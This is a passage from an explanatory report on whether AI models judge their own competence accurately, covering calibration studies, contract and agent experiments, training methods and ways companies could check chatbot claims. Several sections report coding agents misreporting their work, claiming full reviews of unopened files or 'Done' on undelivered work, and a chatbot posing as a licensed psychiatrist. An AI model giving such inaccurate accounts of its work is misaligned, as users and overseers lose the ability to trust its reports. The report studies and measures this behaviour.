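For every model, how widely its predictions varied from row to row was a better guide to its performance than its self-rating. A model that gave nearly the same probability for every patient usually couldn't tell the patients apart. This spread explained about 60 percent of the variation in performance across the tables for GPT-4o and 27 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring the spread doesn't require knowing any correct answers, so a company could use it to screen out unpromising uses before paying for a proper test.

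The researchers also had the models predict other columns in the same tables. For GPT-4o mini, 81 percent of the variation in performance was between tasks within a table and 19 percent was between tables. A model might predict one fact about patients very well and another no better than chance. That makes a broad claim like "I'm good with medical data" hard to support, even after a successful test on one medical question.

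### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Overconfidence causes harm when somebody acts on it. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had the models act as contractors and offered each one nine programming tasks, one at a time. Each task paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success before accepting or declining each task, and it could see its earlier offers, decisions and results.

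The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted these sets slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used all 512 possible nine-task sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the offers overall were bad. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect judgment would average 50 cents per offer.

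The models had instructions to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, but all of them still gave average estimates above 50 percent at the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little but became much more selective, accepting about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved markedly, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

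Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at telling good offers from bad ones. The ten-task example shows how this can happen. If the model that gives 0.9 to its successes and 0.7 to its failures accepts any task it rates above 0.5, it takes all ten and earns $6 − $4 = $2. If it accepts only tasks it rates above 0.8, it takes the six it can do and earns $6. A stricter cutoff can therefore make an overconfident model more useful without changing its estimates, provided they distinguish successes from failures better than chance.

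Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. A contractor who gains $1 for success, loses $1 for failure, and cares only about average profit should accept any offer with a chance of success above 50 percent. A cautious contractor sets a higher cutoff. With a cutoff of 70 percent, for example, losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one (0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3).

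For each model, the researchers found the cutoffs that best fit its decisions, with a separate cutoff for each running total of profit. These cutoffs accounted for nearly all the decisions and were consistent with a contractor who prefers more money to less and dislikes risk. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the models overestimated their chances of success. If a model estimates an 80 percent chance of success on a contract when the true chance is 50 percent, the contract looks worth 60 cents but is worth nothing.

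This test was fairly lenient, because the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the decisions. The models also had to write their estimate immediately before their decision, on the same line, so the estimate may have influenced the decision. The result shows that estimates and decisions agree when someone asks for both, but it is weaker evidence that a similar estimate guides a model's decisions when nobody asks for one.

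### Does confidence improve as the work goes on?

The third experiment tested whether a model's estimates improve once it has started a job and seen the difficulties. It used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software projects. The agent could run up to 70 commands per task, and after each one the researchers asked it how likely it was to succeed in the end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which concerns training agents to make better estimates, justifies asking about eventual success on the grounds that several different next steps may all be valid.

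Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting some separately with and without extended reasoning. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. The models with extended reasoning, including o1 and versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

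The Sonnet models' discrimination between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail rose at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence quickly rose on the tasks they would solve, but it then slowly rose on the tasks they would fail too, which narrowed the gap. Progress updates from such an agent would tend to sound more hopeful the longer it worked, whether or not it was making progress. Several Sonnet models discriminated much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on the finished work.

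Suvarna and colleagues also tested a separate skill, reviewing finished work. They took 32 attempts at each task by Qwen3.5-9B and had each model pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier set, a random pick would have been right 42 percent of the time and a perfect judge 85 percent. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54 percent and GLM-5.2 65 percent. On one task in the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its own 32 attempts as successes when only one was. Its prediction beforehand had been 18 percent, which was much closer to the true success rate.

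### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a model looks overconfident depends partly on the test. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to answer questions and state how likely their answers were to be right. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, but mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

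Because those tests differ in many ways besides difficulty, the researchers built one in which only the difficulty changes. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model then stated its confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the actual probability.

Within one year, the models' average confidence was 34 percent and the actual chance was about 10 percent. Within 20 years, confidence was 81 percent and the actual chance was 92 percent. Confidence rose with the actual chance but by too little, as it does in people. A company could exploit this effect by testing its chatbot on easy questions and advertising that it "never overstates its certainty".

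Unlike Barkan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found a clear advantage for reasoning models. On the life-expectancy test, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance was 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. It was 0.48 for six chat models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. The type of task may explain why the two studies differ. A model can use population statistics to work out a reasonable probability of death, but no such statistics exist for its chance of fixing a particular software bug.

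### Asking about effort instead

Asking a model how confident it is may not be the best way to find out whether it succeeded. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then give ratings from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including their confidence, their ability, the effort the task took and how pleasant it was. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and several smaller open models.

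Ratings of effort and ability generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single scale for each model beat confidence by an average of 6.7 AUROC points for the proprietary models and 8.9 for the open ones. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best scale after seeing the results. Effort ratings were also the least overoptimistic on average. Pleasantness ratings did little to predict whether an answer was right.

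Effort ratings were most useful for tasks that need reasoning. Ratings of ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts, perhaps because a model can produce a wrong date as easily as a right one. The researchers treat the ratings only as signals that may predict errors, which doesn't require a model to experience effort.

The models gave those ratings after answering. In a separate test, models reflected on the scales before answering hard questions and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 28 percent of the time when it had to answer every question, and 32 percent of the time on the questions it chose to answer when it could decline. Reflecting beforehand on its confidence raised the second figure to 35 percent, and reflecting instead on effort raised it to 39 percent. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52 to 53 percent, because it almost never declined. Its ratings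 helped predict which of its answers would be wrong, but it didn't use them to decide when to decline.

### Work that agents say they have finished

An agent can misreport its own work even when its confidence estimates are accurate. A false claim that it reviewed all the files is a statement of fact, like a false claim to hold a medical license. A user will probably believe either claim and often can't easily check it.

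*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports, taken from real conversations between software developers and their agents, with the records of the agents' work. It found that 37 percent of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Most reports make several claims, and the paper's other results imply that about one claim in five was false or unsupported.

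The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents retracted after a user objected, and nearly 70 percent had overstated what the work achieved. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the user didn't have the work. In another, an agent filtered a checking tool's output to show only how many files the tool had checked, then announced "All clean". A later check found an error.

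Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem. The agents' recorded working time averaged about 13 minutes, though it was under six minutes in half the cases. These figures cover only problems that a user noticed, and unnoticed errors could have done far more harm or none.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test of newer models. The researchers asked agents to review every file in a collection, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say what the review had covered. The files were short enough for each model to read in full. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

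In 68 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53 percent of these incomplete runs, it falsely claimed to have done a full review, and in another 27 percent it didn't mention the unopened files. The table shows the results for the eight proprietary models.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Of these: claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
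|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five assignments, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100. Four open models (GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) behaved much like the others. Grok 4.6 rarely made an outright false claim, but it usually left users to assume that the review was complete.

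The false claims also concealed defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

The Claude and GPT agents completed their reviews more often when told to share the work among several assistant agents. Their reports on incomplete reviews didn't become more honest, and those from the Claude models were misleading more often.

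These percentages don't apply to everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the assignments long and tedious after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. They refined the assignments mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the Claude models' results look worse. Another language model sorted the reports into categories, but the researchers determined which files each agent had opened directly from its log. The test still shows that agents can make false reports without any pressure to deceive, on tasks they could have completed.

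Other tests suggest that false reports are less common on short coding jobs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, over hundreds of steps of work. Checks against hidden tests confirmed 13 cases in which an agent had overstated what it had completed. In one, Codex CLI's code passed no hidden tests. The agent first reported that both requested functions were in place, then disclosed that its own tests were failing, so its message could have misled someone who read only the opening.

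Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested models on building other AI agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had produced the required results, but it had never run that version.

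### What the developers report

AI companies now measure their models' false reports and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives a rate of 4.6 percent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026).

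That would be a large improvement, but users still can't assume that 95 percent of what Fable 5 reports is trustworthy. In Smyth and colleagues' test, 40 of Fable 5's 100 runs ended in a misleading report. Both figures could be right, because they come from different tasks with different definitions of a bad report.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the same system card's account of 886 internal Anthropic sessions with Mythos 5. Recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

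Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the faults found in coding work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

None of the independent studies of self-prediction or false reports described here measured GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Progress between versions has been uneven, so a company building on one of these models can't assume that it shares earlier models' faults or keeps their improvements. The company could learn a good deal by having the model predict its success on a few hundred of the product's own tasks, then comparing the predictions and the model's final reports with the actual results.

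## How can a model's statements about its competence be made accurate and checked?

Models may overstate their chances of being right partly because of how developers grade them. On most tests a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only raise the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it guesses a date, it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than one that says it doesn't know.

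### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth uses a rating scale on which that answer might score lower than one containing some false statements.

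"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. If a model has a 0.6 chance of being right, answering earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points at the 0.5 threshold and 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points at 0.9. The model should therefore answer at the lower threshold and say "I don't know" at the higher one.

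Kalai and colleagues want to add these thresholds to established benchmarks, because a new test of honesty would have little effect if the tests that decide rankings still rewarded guessing. Their scheme treats all errors alike, though a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong birthday. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which would differ for every use and group of users. The company behind Quillow, the imaginary therapy chatbot, can account for harm more easily because it knows its product's purpose. It can set a stricter threshold for medication than for breathing exercises.

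The proof shows what the tests reward, but not how much the tests contribute to the overconfidence in today's models. Some false statements have an earlier cause. A model first learns from a collection of text, and it can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in other facts. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this first stage. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

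For example, if nobody has measured Quillow's success rate with panic attacks, no text contains it, and any figure the chatbot gives is a guess.

### Rewarding the true probability

A threshold helps a model decide whether to answer, but a user may want to know the probability itself. A proper scoring rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score, introduced earlier as the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is one such rule. If the true chance of success is 0.6 and the model says q, the average squared error is:

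0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = (q − 0.6)² + 0.24

The error is lowest, at 0.24, when the model outputs 0.6. It rises to 0.25 for an output of 0.5 and to 0.33 for an output of 0.9.

If this rule were the only reward in training, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by giving the model 1 point for a correct answer and then subtracting the squared error. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right then scores 0.36 on average if it states 0.6 and 0.27 if it states 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

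Not every proper scoring rule works here. Logarithmic scoring, a common alternative, has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If Damani and colleagues had used it, a model with a 0.6 chance of answering correctly that honestly reported that confidence would have received an average reward of about −0.07. It could have received 0 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence.

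The researchers tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn higher rewards. Each of the 20,000 training questions required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

The table compares the results with those of the original model and a model rewarded only for correct answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, after grouping answers by confidence.

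| Training | Accuracy on trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other tests, rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse than it was before training. The new reward did much better, but it still left an average gap of 21 points between confidence and success. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A company that trained Quillow this way on questions about stress couldn't assume that Quillow's confidence would be accurate on questions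 about medication.

Asking a model to reflect more improves its calibration much less than this training does. When the researchers told the model rewarded only for correct answers to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Training a model to hand work over

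Damani and colleagues' model gave its confidence after answering, but some products need a decision beforehand about whether the model should answer. A small model on a phone, for example, could answer the questions it can handle and send the rest to a larger model. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six fairly small open models to choose between solving a question and delegating it.

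The researchers had each model attempt every question five times to find out which ones it could solve. They labeled a math question "solve" if at least one attempt was right. For multiple-choice science questions, where guessing often works, they required three right answers.

The math rule is generous, because a model that gets a question right only one time in five has a 67 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. Many questions labeled "solve" may therefore be ones the model usually gets wrong, so a company that gives users a single answer should use a stricter rule.

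Training a model to judge its ability can also change that ability. A model may learn which questions it could solve before training but no longer be able to solve them afterward. The researchers therefore retested each model's problem-solving after training and judged its decisions against the new results.

Models trained on examples that contained only the label kept an average of 34 percent of their original performance on math and 20 percent on science. One kept only 2 percent on math, though two of the larger models kept more than 80 percent. A plausible reason for the losses is that a model trained to reply with a single label stops working through problems. Models that learned to write an explanation before the label kept between 83 and 91 percent of their original performance on average.

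Models trained by reinforcement learning kept about 100 percent of their other skills. Each model wrote its own reasoning and decision, then received a reward of 1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't. The training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior, which probably helped protect those skills.

Reinforcement learning also produced better decisions, and the penalty doesn't seem to explain that. With a similar penalty added to training on examples, two models kept 91 and 98 percent of their math performance. But their decisions scored only 0.63 and 0.66 on a measure that weights solving and delegating equally, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

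A model that attempts the right proportion of questions can still misjudge which ones it can solve. After learning from explanations written by a stronger model, one model chose to attempt 82.4 percent of the math questions and could solve 81.8 percent. Yet only 79 percent of its decisions to attempt or delegate were right. For every 100 questions, it attempted about 11 it couldn't solve and delegated about 10 it could. It would have made slightly more right decisions by attempting everything. With reinforcement learning, the same model made the right decision 87.8 percent of the time.

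If that model gave users the estimate "I can solve about 82 percent of questions like these," the estimate would be accurate, but users would learn little about which questions to give it.

A model could also appear to predict its own failures when it has only learned which questions are generally hard. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues checked this with 722 programming problems and an unrelated model. After they accounted for the overlap between the models' success rates, the trained models' decisions had correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success rates and 0.04 to 0.09 with the unrelated model's. This suggests some self-knowledge, though the correlations are modest.

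A model's decisions about which questions to decline can be useful even when they are imperfect. When the two smallest models sent the math questions they declined to a much larger model, accuracy rose from 60 to 73 percent for one and from 69 to 80 percent for the other. Sending every question to the larger model would have given 86 percent but cost more.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a question

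A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses repeated attempts and distinguishes confidence in one particular answer from the model's expected success rate on the question.

Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 of 100 attempts. Before it answers again, the best estimate of its chance of being right is 60 percent. Once it has written an answer, someone who knew the subject would be 100 percent confident in that answer if it was right and zero percent confident if it was wrong.

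In the earlier formula for the average squared error, (q − 0.6)² + 0.24, the squared term measures how far the model's estimate, q, is from its success rate, 0.6, and the 0.24 comes from the luck of a single attempt. A tester who compares a perfect estimate with one attempt will still record an average squared error of 0.24, and may wrongly blame the model for it. Yang, Wu and colleagues avoided this by collecting 100 answers to each question.

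A chatbot might be good at spotting its own bad answers but unable to predict, before it starts, how well it will do. A company therefore shouldn't use evidence of one ability to support a claim about the other.

### Giving the model test results to quote

A company can test its product and give the chatbot the results to quote, rather than rely on what the model can work out about itself. If a user asks Quillow whether it recognizes panic attacks, it could reply that version 3 correctly identified 172 of 200 descriptions in a test in May 2026. The company would already have evidence for that claim when the chatbot made it, which avoids the legal problem of a success rate invented mid-conversation.

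Yang, Wu and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked three models to estimate their chance of answering each question correctly, then used results from other questions in the same benchmark to correct the estimates. For example, if a model succeeds only 60 percent of the time when it estimates 90 percent, the correction turns 90 into 60. The method, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two estimates.

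The correction reduced the error in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-8B on a set of obscure factual questions, the average squared error fell from 0.47 to 0.03. The exception was gpt-oss-20b on a math benchmark, where the model's own estimates were already very accurate and the correction made them slightly worse.

Some of the largest gains are less impressive than they look. Qwen3-8B was badly overconfident on questions it nearly always got wrong, so lowering its confidence on all of them would remove most of the error, but it wouldn't help a user find the few questions the model could answer. Because isotonic regression keeps the model's estimates in the same order, it can't fix a model that is more confident about its failures than its successes.

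For two of the three models, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity before the model answered usually did better than the corrected estimates. The classifier takes almost no compute to run, but building one requires access to the model's internals, which many companies lack because they only rent a model over the internet.

Measured results are also weak evidence about tasks nobody has tested. Working with data tables, Ren and colleagues found that a model may do well on one question about patients and no better than chance on another. Quillow's score of 172 out of 200 comes from written accounts of panic attacks, so it doesn't show how well Quillow handles obsessive thoughts. If a user asks about those, Quillow should say that the company hasn't tested it on them.

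The results can also become misleading when the product changes. When Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues applied decisions learned for an 8-billion-parameter model to a 1.7-billion-parameter one, the share of questions marked "solve" was 11 percentage points too high. With decisions learned for the smaller model, the share was off by only 0.3 points. An upgrade would more often make a chatbot underclaim, but updates can also make a product worse at particular tasks. The company should therefore withdraw the quoted results when it changes the model.

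### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, states that Claude should be calibrated about its own confidence and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Emilie, the Character.AI chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist with an invented license number, would have violated the second requirement if a worried user had asked whether it was an AI and it had said no.

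OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on August 18, 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could matter when a user assumes that a chatbot is a qualified therapist.

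Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe goals for how a model should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the spec a "north star" and present tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow it. Such tests are useful to a company choosing a model, but a document about intended behavior can't substantiate a claim about a product's actual behavior.

The company selling the product may also give the model different instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged developers who build on OpenAI's models to follow OpenAI's own principles on matters such as customization, but generally didn't require it. Quillow's company could tell a cautious model to sound warm and certain, and its users would never see the instruction.

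### Do users want honest uncertainty?

Commercial pressure may favor confident answers. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the changes reflected user feedback.

This is weak evidence that people prefer overconfidence. OpenAI described the caveats it removed as unnecessary, and a warning that appears on every answer doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. The update also reduced overly declarative phrasing and, according to OpenAI, made answers more accurate. The company didn't publish figures that separate these effects.

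The blood-pressure app provides a little more evidence. People with unexpectedly high readings enjoyed it less, but they were reacting to bad news about their health, not to a chatbot's statement that it might be wrong.

A company that shortens its chatbot's responses to please users may also make the chatbot's confidence less accurate without intending to. OpenAI cut its models' default thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, reasoning about uncertainty more than doubled the length of the model's output, and omitting that reasoning raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

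A company could test these preferences by randomly showing users the same answers with no stated confidence, accurate confidence or exaggerated confidence. It would record how much users liked each answer and how often they acted on a wrong one. If users rated the exaggerated version higher but made more mistakes with it, the company would know not to train its chatbot on ratings alone.

### How to check what a chatbot says about itself

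Checking should start with realistic conversations, because users tend to ask a chatbot "Can you help with this?" or "Are you sure?", often after several messages about something else, and few ask for a probability. Quillow's company could randomly sample conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and add scripted ones for rare but serious situations. Reviewers would pick out every statement about the chatbot's abilities, credentials or completed work.

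Some of a model's statements about its competence can be checked without an experiment. Any claim by a chatbot to hold a medical license is false, and the company can check the product's logs to see whether the chatbot read a file it says it read. The rest have to be restated as predictions that could turn out wrong. For example, "I'm good at suggesting exercises for anxiety" could become "clinicians will judge my suggestion suitable at least 80 percent of the time". If nobody can think of a result that would count against a statement, the company should stop the chatbot from making it.

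The company would then have Quillow estimate its chance of success on each of a few hundred requests, attempt each one several times, and have clinicians grade the results without seeing the estimates. It should report the results separately for each kind of request. Suppose Quillow's estimate is always 80 percent, and it succeeds on 270 of 300 requests about everyday stress and 50 of 100 about panic attacks. The estimate is too low for stress and far too high for panic attacks, but Quillow would look perfectly calibrated if the company reported only the overall success rate, which is exactly 80 percent. With only 100 requests about panic attacks, the true success rate there could be about 10 points higher or lower than 50 percent, which is still well below the estimate.

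The company should also vary the user's attitude. One version of a request might begin by telling Quillow that it's better than any therapist and can surely handle panic attacks. Another might call chatbots useless. Suppose Quillow puts its chance of success at 90 percent with the flattering user and 60 percent with the skeptical one, but succeeds 75 percent of the time with both. Its average confidence matches its success rate, so a test that pooled the two users would miss that its confidence changes with the user's attitude while its ability doesn't. Repeating a neutral version of the request several times would show how much Quillow's estimate varies by chance.

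The whole check, like an accuracy test, needs to be repeated after each update. Even a change meant only to make Quillow sound friendlier could lead it to make bigger claims about its abilities. Until the new results are in, the chatbot can still describe what it does but shouldn't say how well it does it.
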